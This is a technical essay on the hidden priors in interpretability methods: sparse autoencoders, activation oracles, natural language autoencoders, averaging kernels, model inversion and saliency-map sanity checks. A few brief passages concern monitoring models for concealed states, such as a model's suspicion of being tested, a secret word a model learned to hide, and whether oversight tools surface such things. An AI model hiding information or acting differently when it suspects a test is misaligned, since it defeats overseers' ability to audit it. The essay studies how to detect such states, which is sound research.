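This is a better way to choose a probe than habit, and it makes the prior explicit. But the choice is still limited to the probes on the researcher's list, and the score depends on the concept and the labelled examples. The score, like a probe's accuracy, doesn't show that the network uses the property.

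### Sparse autoencoders as projections

A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled concepts, so it avoids the most obvious assumption in probing. It works in two steps:

z = g(Wx + b)

reconstruction = Dz

The encoder turns an activation x into a list z of strengths, one for each dictionary entry. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction, stored in D, by its strength and adds up the results. Most versions also add a constant vector. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction, often plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the strengths. That penalty can be read as a prior under which zero is the most likely value of each strength and larger strengths are exponentially less likely.

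The function g adds another assumption. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that common encoders compute v = Wx + b and then project v onto a permitted set, replacing it with the nearest point in that set. The architecture fixes the set before training starts.

| Encoder | Permitted set | Example: v = (5, 3, 1, −2) becomes | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
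| ReLU | All lists with no negative numbers | (5, 3, 1, 0) | Those that a flat boundary separates from the rest |
| TopK, with k = 1 | Lists with no negative numbers and at most k non-zero ones | (5, 0, 0, 0) | Those that differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions |
| JumpReLU, with threshold 2 | A combination of two sets: the ReLU set, and lists made only of 0s and 1s | (5, 3, 0, 0) | Those that a flat boundary separates from the rest |

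JumpReLU needs two projections because it does two things. It subtracts the threshold θ and applies ReLU, and then it adds θ back to every entry that passed:

g(v) = ReLU(v − θ) + θ × H(v − θ)

H is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise, so applying it is equivalent to shifting by one half and then projecting onto lists of 0s and 1s.

The last column of the table follows from where each dictionary entry is active. A ReLU or JumpReLU entry is active on one side of a flat boundary through the space of activations, so it can respond exclusively to one concept only if that concept lies alone on that side. A TopK entry is active only when its score is among the k highest. This allows the region where it is active to have a more flexible shape, but every activation gets the same number of active entries, whether it needs 3 or 30.

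Hindupur and colleagues tested this on data that broke each assumption. In the first test, each concept was a cluster of points in two dimensions, and a straight line could separate some clusters from the rest but not others. They scored each dictionary's best entries by F1, which is 1 when an entry is active on all of a concept's examples and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a separable cluster and at most 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK's scores were mediocre on both, although its best single entry captured the separable cluster well.

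The second test used five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK's error on a cluster fell below 20% of the cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU used more entries for clusters with more dimensions.

They also designed an encoder, SpaDE, to handle both problems. It measures an activation's distance from a set of learned reference points and projects the result onto lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters in the first test. It also had the best single-concept entries for parts of speech in a small language model and for classes of photographs in the image model DINOv2. SpaDE itself assumes that distance separates concepts, and it sometimes splits one concept into several.

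The two cluster tests confirm the theory, but they don't show how often real networks break the assumptions, because the researchers built the clusters to break them. The tests on trained networks are more realistic, but they treat parts of speech and photograph classes as the correct concepts. An entry that matched another pattern the network uses would therefore get a low score.

### Concepts with holes and curves

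Using several dictionary entries together only partly relaxes the flat-boundary assumption. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of examples and ask when a group of ReLU entries can all be active at once on those examples and on no others. The region where they are all active is always convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

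Suppose a network arranges the colours in a ring with grey at the centre. Any convex region that contains the whole ring also contains grey, so no group of ReLU entries can pick out "colourful" in this way. A group can pick out grey because its flat boundaries can together enclose grey and exclude the ring, which a single entry's boundary cannot do. Even where suitable entries could exist, training may fail to find them. These results don't apply to TopK, where an entry's region depends on the entries it competes with and can have several separate pieces.

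Rings like this occur in language models. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that one layer of Llama-3.1-8B places the days of the week around a loop and colours on a curved surface. Manifolds here are curved, low-dimensional shapes like these. When they moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's answer probabilities also changed gradually. This suggests that the model uses the loop, and that the loop isn't just an artefact of plotting.

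A dictionary could represent a loop in three ways. In capture, one small, fixed group of entries describes every point on the loop. In shattering, different entries cover different parts of it. In dilution, many overlapping entries are active and no small group accounts for the whole loop. Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture occurs if reconstruction is good, a group of k entries spans the k dimensions that the shape occupies, and no two entries have a cosine similarity of 1/(2k − 1) or more. For a circle in a plane, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3. The proof assumes an ideal method of choosing how strongly each entry is active, which a trained encoder only approximates.

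To see what happens in practice, they first trained TopK dictionaries on mixtures of 48 known shapes. The dictionaries captured the shapes best with about 4 active entries. Fewer active entries broke up the shapes, and more diluted them. They then trained five types of dictionary on Llama-3.1-8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. These all spread each shape over far more entries than it had dimensions. When representing calendar years, some entries tracked the final digit and became active every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

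A researcher who read the dictionary entries for the days of the week one at a time would probably report several separate day concepts. The network represents the days as a single loop, and the separation comes largely from the dictionary's format, in which each entry is a single direction. This happened despite high reconstruction scores. Bhalla and colleagues can recover some shapes afterwards by grouping entries that tend to be active together or to exclude each other, but they call this a workaround.

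Naming the entries adds another prior, because the person or language model naming them can only use the concepts they have. Zhang and colleagues point out that an entry active on both tigers and cars looks like a mixture because English has no word for what they share. The entry may still be detecting one consistent pattern.

### Activation oracles

A verbalizer can use any words, so it needs no fixed dictionary, but its training determines which words are likely. An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers create one by fine-tuning a language model on activations paired with questions whose answers they already know. In one dataset, an earlier message asks an assistant for a paradox about quantum mechanics. The oracle receives an activation from the conversation and learns to answer that the assistant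 engages the user with such paradoxes.

Before this stage, researchers often train the oracle to reproduce the words that came before the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that after two or three million examples of this, oracles sometimes responded to a question with an attempted reconstruction of those words instead of an answer. In these cases, the first stage of training had outweighed the second.

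The oracle's answer can also come from the question itself. In the same experiments, rewording the question changed scores by about 10% in either direction. If someone asks whether the model thinks a user is Russian, the oracle can infer from the question that "yes" is plausible. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* presents a method that is meant to avoid this by first writing out what it can recover from the activation without using the question.

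### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) have no question to take hints from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one as follows:

1. Run the target model on a piece of text and record the activation h at the last word, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through. Rescale it to a length of 1.
2. Make a copy of the target model to serve as the verbalizer. Its fixed prompt asks for four or five snippets of text describing the activation, which takes the place of one word in the prompt.
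3. Make a second copy to serve as the reconstructor, and remove the layers after the one that produced h. It reads the description and predicts h.
4. Ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize many pieces of text. Train the verbalizer to write the matching summary from each activation, and the reconstructor to predict the activation from the summary. This is the warm start, and it typically explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.
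5. Switch to reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones with lower reconstruction error more probable. The reconstructor meanwhile learns to predict the activations from the new descriptions.
6. Throughout step 5, penalize the verbalizer for drifting from its behaviour after the warm start.

The finished systems explain 60% to 80% of the variance. Without the warm start, some early runs began producing garbled text even as their reconstruction improved. Activation maximization similarly produces noise when it has no regularizer.

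The instructions to Claude in step 4 contain much of the prior. They call for the four or five features a language model would be using to predict the next words, rather than a plain summary. They also suggest types of feature, such as genre, syntax and narrative momentum, and require the last item to describe the end of the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. Claude's style of short paragraphs with bold headings was still present after the reinforcement learning. If an NLA's description ends with a remark about the final word, the format alone explains why the remark is there, but not which word it names.

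### The KL penalty as a prior

The penalty in step 6 is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It lets us write down the NLA's prior exactly, at least for an ideal verbalizer with a fixed reconstructor.

For one activation h, let π(z) be the probability that the verbalizer writes description z. Let ref(z|h) be the probability that the reference model, the verbalizer as it was after the warm start, would write it. Let r(z) be the reward, and β the weight of the penalty. Training tries to maximize

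Σ π(z) r(z) − β Σ π(z) ln[π(z) / ref(z|h)]

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence. Since r(z) equals β ln exp(r(z)/β), both sums fit inside one logarithm:

−β Σ π(z) ln[π(z) / (ref(z|h) × exp(r(z)/β))]

The product in the inner brackets is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to 1 over all descriptions. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives one:

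π*(z) = ref(z|h) × exp(r(z)/β) / Z

The whole expression is then β ln Z − β KL(π, π*). Z does not depend on the verbalizer, and the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*. The best possible verbalizer is therefore π*.

This has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model acts as the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood, and β sets how much the prior counts. If the reward is minus the squared reconstruction error, the likelihood is equivalent to assuming that each number in the activation contains Gaussian noise with variance β/2. When β is large, even big mismatches can be explained as noise, so the reference model mostly determines the output.

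Suppose the reference model is nine times as likely to write "dog" as "wolf", but the reconstruction error is 0.30 for "dog" and 0.26 for "wolf". With β = 0.1, the better fit multiplies the odds of "wolf" by exp(0.4), or about 1.5, so the verbalizer is still about six times as likely to write "dog". With β = 0.01, it multiplies them by exp(4), or about 55, so the verbalizer is about six times as likely to write "wolf", even though the activation and the target model are the same.

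Fraser-Taliente and colleagues based the reward on the logarithm of the error. If the reward r is minus this logarithm, halving the error multiplies a description's odds by 2^(1/β), regardless of the error's initial size. They report that removing the logarithm may be better, because doing so gave much better writing at the same reconstruction score and only slightly slowed training.

Real training only approximates π*. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains that reinforcement learning of this type minimizes a reverse KL divergence. This divergence heavily penalizes a verbalizer for writing things that π* makes improbable, but penalizes it less for never writing some things that π* makes probable. A verbalizer of limited ability may therefore settle on one reading of an activation and omit another that fits equally well. Some training programs also adjust β automatically to keep the divergence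 from the prior near a target, which changes the prior's weight during training.

### Why the reference is not a pure prior

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the penalty as a comparison with the verbalizer's own distribution after the warm start. This distribution contains information from the activation, which a prior should not. The warm-started verbalizer already receives the activation, and a warm-started NLA could not explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance if its descriptions ignored it.

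One can split the reference into two parts. Let p(z) be the probability of description z averaged over many activations. Then

ref(z|h) = p(z) × [ref(z|h) / p(z)]

and the ratio in brackets shows how much this particular activation changed the description's probability. If the reference favours "dog" over "wolf" by 9 to 1 for this activation, and by 3 to 1 on average, then a factor of 3 comes from habit and another factor of 3 comes from the activation. The second factor still isn't free of assumptions, because the verbalizer learned how to read activations from Claude's summaries. A penalty based on a language model that never receives the activation would be closer to a pure prior.

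A verbalizer can also draw on knowledge in its own weights, which start as a copy of the target model's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of biases in the reward models used to train chatbots. Its NLA sometimes named the Oxford study, although the NLA's own training text never mentioned it. This is useful to an auditor because the knowledge came from the target model. But it could have come through the copied weights rather than the activation, so it doesn't show that the model was thinking about the study at that moment.

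### What the reconstruction reward favours

The likelihood in an NLA also contains assumptions, because the reconstructor learns alongside the verbalizer. If the verbalizer always wrote "wolf" for activations about dogs, the reconstructor could learn to turn "wolf" into a dog activation, and the reward would still be high. Šekrst and Geld therefore argue that reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that the description is true. The false warm-start summaries in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* fit this argument, since they barely lowered the reconstruction score.

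*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports similar evidence from a related verbalizer by Chalnev. The verbalizer's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their items or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. This rules out one kind of private code, in which the information depends on exact wording and not mostly on meaning, but a consistently false statement would still support reconstruction after translation.

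The reward for including information also depends on how much of the activation's variance it explains, which may have little to do with its importance. Suppose the model's suspicion of being tested accounts for 1% of the variance. Because activations have length 1, mentioning the suspicion can reduce the average squared error by at most 0.01. With a squared-error reward and β = 0.01, that multiplies the odds of mentioning it by at most about 2.7. If the reference model is three times as likely to omit the suspicion as to mention it, omission would still be more likely.

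In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found signs of this problem in NLAs for Qwen3-8B, an open language model. In the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, the descriptions improved on every test. By round 500, reconstruction was still improving, but the descriptions had become worse at revealing the method behind a mathematical answer and the period in which a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details which help reconstruction may have displaced more useful ones. For most of the training, the descriptions kept getting better at other tasks, such as revealing a secret word that the model had learned to hide.

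The choice of layer also matters. In the experiment with the Oxford study, NLA explanations for a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward-model bias, while those for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only the specific biases. Bazzani and Mossing therefore fed activations from 28 layers into their verbalizer, along with a summary of earlier positions in the text. The reconstructor still predicted only layer 24, so the verbalizer was rewarded for including information from other layers only if it helped with that prediction.

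Bazzani and Mossing also added a second reward, for a final 50 rounds, in which a language model judged whether the verbalizer's claims about the text were true. In the formula for π*, this multiplies each description's probability by exp(judge's reward/β). This factor made the descriptions more accurate, but it comes from the judge's reading of the text, not from the activation. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is harder to mark as false.

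## Calculating which parts of an output the model determines

A researcher who has written down a method's prior and likelihood can calculate how strongly the target model constrains each part of the output. The calculation is exact if the model is linear and the prior and errors are Gaussian. Two cases are small enough to work out by hand.

### The picture of a linear unit

Suppose a unit's response to an input x is w·x, meaning that it multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. The prior is a bell curve with mean m and covariance S. The covariance is a table with each feature's variance on the diagonal and, elsewhere, how much each pair of features varies together. Activation maximization then looks for the x that maximizes

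k × w·x − ½ (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

where k sets how much the response counts relative to the prior. At the maximum the slope is zero, so

k w − S⁻¹(x − m) = 0

and multiplying by S gives

x = m + k S w

The unit contributed only w. The picture shows S·w, which mixes the unit's weights with the prior's covariance.

For example, two uncorrelated features with variances of 100 and 1 give S = diag(100, 1). If m = 0, k = 1 and w = (0.1, 1), the picture is (100 × 0.1, 1 × 1) = (10, 1). The picture contains ten times as much of the first feature as the second, even though the unit weights the second ten times as heavily. This is because the prior penalizes large values of the first feature only lightly, so the search settles on a large value for it. Each feature adds 1 to the unit's response of 2.

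A prior can even add features that the unit doesn't respond to. Let the first feature be a lawn mower and the second be grass, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9 between them, and let w = (1, 0). Then S·w = (1, 0.9), so the picture contains grass at 90% of the mower's strength, although grass has no effect on the unit's response. This is a two-feature version of the lawn-mower problem with DGN-AM's generator.

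For a nonlinear unit, the slope is still zero at the finished picture, so the same equation holds with the unit's gradient at that picture in place of w. The gradient takes little computation, and a researcher can show it beside the picture.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists encountered the difference between w and S·w when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call the classifier's weights a filter because they extract a signal from the recordings. A pattern, by contrast, shows how strongly the signal appears in each recording channel.

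In the simplest example from Haufe and colleagues, channel 1 records a signal plus a heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat. The best filter, (1, −1), subtracts the heartbeat, so channel 2 gets as much weight as channel 1 even though it contains none of the signal. In a second example, the channel with no information about the class gets twice the weight of the informative one, because its noise is correlated with the other channel's noise and helps cancel it. To convert a filter into a pattern, they multiply it by the covariance of the data and divide by the variance of the filter's output. In the second example, this turns the filter (1, 2) into a multiple of (1, 0), which correctly shows that the signal is only in channel 1.

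Apart from the mean and overall scale, activation maximization of a linear unit therefore returns the unit's pattern, computed with the prior's covariance instead of the data's. If the two covariances match, the picture correctly shows what inputs tend to look like when the unit responds strongly. Otherwise, it shows what such inputs would look like in a hypothetical population with the prior's covariance.

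Haufe and colleagues recommend patterns to anyone who wants to know where in the brain a signal is, such as a surgeon deciding where to cut. In that case, the weights are part of the classifier the researcher uses to study the brain. In activation maximization, the weights are part of the model being studied, so a researcher who wants to know what the unit computes needs the filter rather than the picture.

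Concept probes are closer to the brain recordings, because the researcher trains the probe using the activations as data. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains that a filter shows where a concept can be detected, while a pattern shows where it is. The two directions coincide only if the activations vary equally in every direction. Removing the filter direction from the activations still lets another linear probe read the concept, but removing the pattern direction prevents any linear probe from reading it. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) extended the distinction to deep networks and warned that distractors in the data largely determine the direction of a linear model's weights.

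### Two pixels from one measurement

The second case is an inversion of a two-pixel image. Under the prior, each pixel has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The measurement covers only the first pixel and has noise of variance 0.25.

With bell curves, the best estimate of a pixel is the measurement times a gain (because the prior means are zero here). The gain is the pixel's covariance with the measurement divided by the measurement's variance, which is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25:

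gain for pixel 1 = 1 / 1.25 = 0.8

gain for pixel 2 = 0.9 / 1.25 = 0.72

Suppose the true pixels are (1, −1) and the measurement happens to be exactly 1. The reconstruction is (0.8, 0.72), so the second pixel is bright when it should be dark. (With a prior correlation of −0.9, the same measurement would have given −0.72.)

If the true second pixel changes and the first stays the same, the reconstruction doesn't change. The reconstructed second pixel would still pass some checks that seem reasonable. It changes when the activation changes, so it isn't a constant that the method always fills in. The uncertainty about it also falls, from a variance of 1 before the measurement to 0.35 after.

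Guesses like 0.72 will still usually be close if most images have similar neighbouring pixels. The true image here is unusual because its pixels differ by about 4.5 standard deviations under the prior. A researcher cannot use a pixel like this one to tell whether a network has detected something unusual.

### The averaging kernel

Atmospheric scientists face this problem when they infer temperatures at many heights from a few satellite measurements. Rodgers (2001), in *Atmospheric Remote Sensing*, describes their standard tool, the averaging kernel A. It is a table of how much each estimated value changes when each true value changes by one unit. For the two pixels, it is

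| | True pixel 1 | True pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated pixel 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Estimated pixel 2 | 0.72 | 0 |

Averaged over the noise, the estimate is then

expected estimate = A × truth + (I − A) × prior mean

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The diagonal of A shows how sensitive each estimate is to its own true value, which is 0.8 for the first pixel and 0 for the second. The 0.72 off the diagonal comes from the first pixel by way of the prior's correlation. The prior mean of the second pixel enters its estimate at full weight.

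The sum of the diagonal, or trace, counts how many independent quantities the data measured. Rodgers calls it the degrees of freedom for signal. Here it is 0.8 out of a possible 2.

This count can be far lower than the number of measurements. In one of Rodgers's examples, an infrared instrument takes 894 measurements to estimate a profile at 30 levels of the atmosphere, but they determine only about 2.5 degrees of freedom, so the prior has to determine most of the profile. To count the degrees of freedom, one finds the independent directions in which the profile can vary and how strongly each affects the measurements, which is called its singular value. Each direction contributes λ²/(1 + λ²), where λ is its singular value times the prior's standard deviation, divided by the noise's standard deviation. The four largest singular values in this example are 5.345, 3.498, 0.033 and 0.0046. With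 a noise standard deviation of 0.03 and a prior variance of about 1, they contribute roughly 1, 1, 0.55 and 0.02.

Other problems are much better determined. *Laboratory study of mineral dust optical properties* (2026) reports 8.07 degrees of freedom for 9 estimated parameters. The diagonal entries are close to 1 for most parameters but clearly lower for one particle size, so the reader knows to distrust that estimate.

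The averaging kernel also helps test a hypothesis about the truth against a reconstruction. *A retrieval strategy for interactive ensemble data assimilation* (2010) subtracts (I − A) × prior mean from the reconstruction and compares the remainder with A × the hypothesized truth. For the two pixels, A × (1, −1) and A × (1, 1) both equal (0.8, 0.72), so the reconstruction doesn't favor either hypothesis.

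A is defined by how the output responds to the truth, so it applies to any method with numerical outputs, including a trained inverter whose prior nobody wrote down. The researcher slightly changes the original image, records the new activations, runs the inverter again and measures how the reconstruction changed. Dosovitskiy and Brox's inverters produced colours from greyscale descriptors, and these colours would behave like the second pixel. They depend on the content of the picture, but recolouring the original without changing its grey levels could not affect them.

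### Mapping the invented part of an image

An MRI scanner can work faster by taking only some of the measurements an image requires, but the reconstruction method then has to supply the rest, and any false structure it adds could lead to a wrong diagnosis. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) separates the contributions of the measurements and the method by splitting each image into a measurement component and a null component. The null component can change without affecting any measurement.

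The toy unit that adds two pixels shows how the split works. For an activation of 10, the measurement component is (5, 5), and the null component is any pair that adds up to zero:

(10, 0) = (5, 5) + (5, −5)

(3, 7) = (5, 5) + (−2, 2)

The method's prior determined the second term in each case. In real measurements, some directions have an effect too small to detect above the noise. Bhadra and colleagues also count these directions as null when their effect falls below a chosen tolerance.

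They call the difference between the reconstructed null component and the true one a hallucination map. To test it, they simulated a scanner that took a third of the usual measurements and compared three reconstruction methods. The first was a neural network trained on 2,500 scans of adult brains. The other two were not trained on scans. One used a total variation penalty, and the other allowed only images that an untrained network could produce. On adult brains, the trained network hallucinated visibly less, while the other two methods smoothed away fine structures. On scans of children with epilepsy, taken on different machines, the trained network lost that advantage and introduced false structures.

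The map also distinguished an error caused by measurement noise from errors caused by the prior. In one adult scan, all three methods produced the same false structure, which appeared in the ordinary error map but not in the hallucination map. A different prior would not have fixed it.

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) points out that these maps can be impractical because they require the true image. A researcher who inverts the activations of a known photograph has that image and can draw the map. Activation maximization has no true image, but a researcher can still compute the null component to see which parts of the output the model did not determine.

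Some methods separate the two components during reconstruction. *Consecutive Posterior Fusion for Diffusive Recovery of Unobservable Image Structures* (2026) works with a type of diffusion model that keeps the component the measurements determine and fills in only the null component, so a reader can look at each separately.

### From linear examples to networks

A real network is not linear, but it is approximately linear for small enough changes to one input. The Jacobian J is the table of how much each activation changes when each pixel changes slightly. Replacing the linear measurement with J gives a local averaging kernel:

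A = S Jᵀ (J S Jᵀ + N)⁻¹ J

Here N is the noise covariance. For the two pixels, J = (1, 0) and N = 0.25, and the formula gives the values in the table above.

Trained classifiers can have very large local null spaces. *Neural Expansion* (2026) examines networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 3,072 numbers each. At a typical image, only 10 to 15 singular values of the Jacobian for the next-to-last layer are clearly above zero. Small changes to the image in the remaining directions, which make up more than 99.5% of the total, barely affect that layer. If an inverter produces a sharp, detailed image from that layer, most of the detail must depend on the prior.

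The researcher has to decide how small an effect to treat as zero. *Learning to Compress* (2024) counts the singular values above a threshold, and N plays the same role as that threshold in the formula for A. N represents how close a match the researcher requires, as C does in Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversions. It is not really measurement noise, because a network run twice on the same input normally gives the same activations. If N is zero, every direction with any effect at all counts as fully measured.

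The local result may also fail for larger changes. Suppose a unit adds the squares of two pixel values, so its activation at (3, 4) is 25. The direction (4, −3) is locally null. A tenth of a step in that direction, to (3.4, 3.7), gives 25.25, but a full step, to (7, 1), gives 50. The problem is worse for a unit that is switched off. Its gradient is zero in every direction, so the calculation treats all the pixels as irrelevant, although a larger change to one of them might switch the unit on.

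*A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) defines null spaces for whole nonlinear networks by first mapping the input into a larger space. A small change to the input usually alters both the null component and the rest, so this method doesn't give researchers simple directions to follow in the image. Making the full change to the image and running the network again is a more practical check.

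### How coordinates change the answer

In the first worked case, the unit weighted the second feature most and the picture showed mainly the first. Both results depend on the units of measurement. If we measure the first feature in a unit ten times as large, its variance falls from 100 to 1 and its weight rises from 0.1 to 1. Then w and the picture are both (1, 1), so the mismatch disappears. Converting the picture back into the old units gives (10, 1), so the picture hasn't changed. Comparing w with S·w therefore makes sense for pixels on a shared brightness scale, but not for features that have no common unit.

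The measurement component has a similar weakness. If the toy unit's second pixel is recorded in units half as large, the same calculation divides the activation of 10 into (8, 2) instead of (5, 5), after converting back to the original units. The null directions stay the same, because raising one pixel and lowering the other by an equal amount never changes the sum, but the point from which the null component is measured changes.

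Averaging kernels are less sensitive to how the features are described. Changing the units leaves the diagonal of A unchanged, but combining features can change it. If we describe the two-pixel image by its average brightness and the difference between its pixels, the diagonal becomes 0.76 and 0.04 instead of 0.8 and 0, though the total is still 0.8. The measurement determines much of the average and almost none of the difference, so "the second pixel was not measured" is correct but is only one way to describe what is missing.

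The total also depends on more than the network, because A contains S and N. If both pixels had a prior variance of 100 instead of 1, the trace would be 0.998. The measurement would be the same, but it would determine more of the output because the prior would be vaguer.

### When the activations identify the input

If A is the identity matrix, then I − A is zero and the prior mean has no effect on the output. Language models can come close to this ideal because their inputs are discrete. A prompt is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, so there are finitely many prompts up to a given length.

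Suppose a unit computes x₁ + 0.01 x₂, where both pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 9. An activation of 3.07 can only come from (3, 7), whatever the prior, as long as the prior doesn't rule that pair out. If the pixels could be fractions, (3.01, 6) would also fit. If both weights were 1, different whole-number pairs could give the same activation, but with weights drawn at random from a continuous range, two pairs would almost never give exactly the same one.

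Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for any two different prompts, the transformer weights that give both the same activation at the last token form a set of zero volume. Random starting weights fall in that set with probability zero, and gradient descent does not move them into it in any finite number of steps. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no pair with the same activation.

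The result still assumes that the input consists of real tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that language models are invertible only for restricted inputs. This restriction is a hard constraint like those discussed earlier, but it is harmless because every prompt satisfies it.

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the activations at every position in one layer. The first activation depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces it, then keeps that token and moves to the second position. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model, it recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average. About a tenth of the prompts were random tokens, so a prior over sensible English would not have helped to guess them.

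**Noise.** Unique activations can still be very close together. In the toy example, (3, 7) and (3, 8) give 3.07 and 3.08, so an error of more than 0.005 can make the wrong pair fit better, and a prior would again have to choose. The same rule holds for SIPIT, which is guaranteed to succeed if the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the activations of any two candidate tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the closest pair among 100,000 prompts was only 0.001 apart in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested what happens when activations are rounded. No prompts collided at 8 bits per number, but a few did at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. (Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits is a different operation, and SIPIT still recovered every prompt after it.)

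**Late layers.** Prompts do not necessarily become harder to distinguish in later layers. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart in the last layer. Von Strauss attributes the growth in distances between prompts largely to activations getting longer with depth, and found that the distances stay roughly stable once rescaled. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) inverted the last layer of GPT-2 with a different search and recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly. Using twice as many steps and five times as many candidate tokens raised this to 97.5%, so the search caused most of the earlier failures. The method can also detect its mistakes without the original text, by running the recovered tokens through the model and comparing the resulting activations with the original ones. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders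 of magnitude larger for wrong recoveries than for correct ones.

Most verbalizers receive a single activation rather than one for every position. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem covers this case, since the last activation alone identifies the prompt, but they leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt to future work. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that feeds a single activation to a language model, which then writes out the text. This method recovered roughly half the tokens in 16-token Wikipedia passages. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score for matching words fell from about 0.60 with 8 tokens to 0.36 with 64, while recovery of the general topic declined much less. The best layer varied by model and was as late as layer 26 for Gemma-7B.

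The decoder's errors are plausible. One passage was about submissions to the 37th Academy Awards and mentioned 18 films, but the decoder reconstructed it with the 80th Academy Awards and 14 films. In principle, the activation contained enough information to identify the correct numbers, but the decoder could not extract them and wrote others that fit the sentence. A researcher with access to the target model could detect such errors by running the reconstructed passage through it and comparing the new activation with the recorded one.

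## Running the method with the model scrambled or removed

The calculations above need a formula for the method, or at least numerical outputs that a researcher can measure while changing the input slightly. A null control works for any method, including one that writes paragraphs. The researcher removes or scrambles the information from the target model, runs the method again and compares the two outputs. Four controls are common:

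- Replacing the target model's weights with random numbers removes everything it learned. The architecture, the input data and the method's own prior remain.
- Shuffling labels breaks the link between inputs and their correct labels. A researcher can shuffle a probe's labels, or retrain a classifier on shuffled ones. The inputs keep their structure, and the probe or classifier can still memorize.
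- Supplying activations from a different input removes the information about this input. Anything that all of the model's activations share remains.
- Giving a verbalizer only text, or only the question, removes the activations altogether. The verbalizer's own knowledge and any hints in the question remain.

An output that doesn't change under a control isn't evidence about whatever the control removed, although it may still be correct. If a verbalizer outputs "English" for every activation, it will be correct for every English text, but its output gives no information about the activation.

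An output that changes with the activation may still come mostly from the prior. Suppose an activation fits dogs and wolves equally well, and the verbalizer writes "dog" because its prior favours dogs. Given an activation from a tax form, it writes "tax form". The activation therefore affects the output, but the choice of "dog" over "wolf" still came from the prior. Similarly, the estimate of the second pixel in the two-pixel inversion changes with the activation, although nothing measured that pixel.

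### Saliency maps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested methods for producing saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's decision. They replaced the weights of one classifier, Inception v3, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output end, and compared the new maps with the originals. They also trained smaller networks on pictures of digits and clothing with shuffled labels. These networks memorized more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures.

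Maps of the plain gradient, which shows how much a small change in each pixel would affect the output, changed substantially in both tests. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, showed little sensitivity to the weights. (An earlier version of the paper described them as completely unaffected, which a correction in the code repository, *sanity checks saliency*, withdraws.)

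For several methods that roughly multiply the gradient by the image, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. A bird's outline stayed visible after several stages of randomization, and the maps still correlated with the originals if one ignored plus and minus signs. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. For example, multiplying a row of four pixels (0, 0, 9, 8) by the random gradient (0.5, −1, 0.3, −0.7) gives (0, 0, 2.7, −5.6). The black background stays at zero and the bright object stands out, so the map looks reasonable even though the gradient is meaningless.

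The architecture can also produce a convincing map. Adebayo and colleagues show that a single layer with a random filter produces maps that outline edges, because the same units are active throughout a uniform region and different ones at an edge. A map that outlines a bird may therefore reflect the edges in the image rather than anything the model learned.

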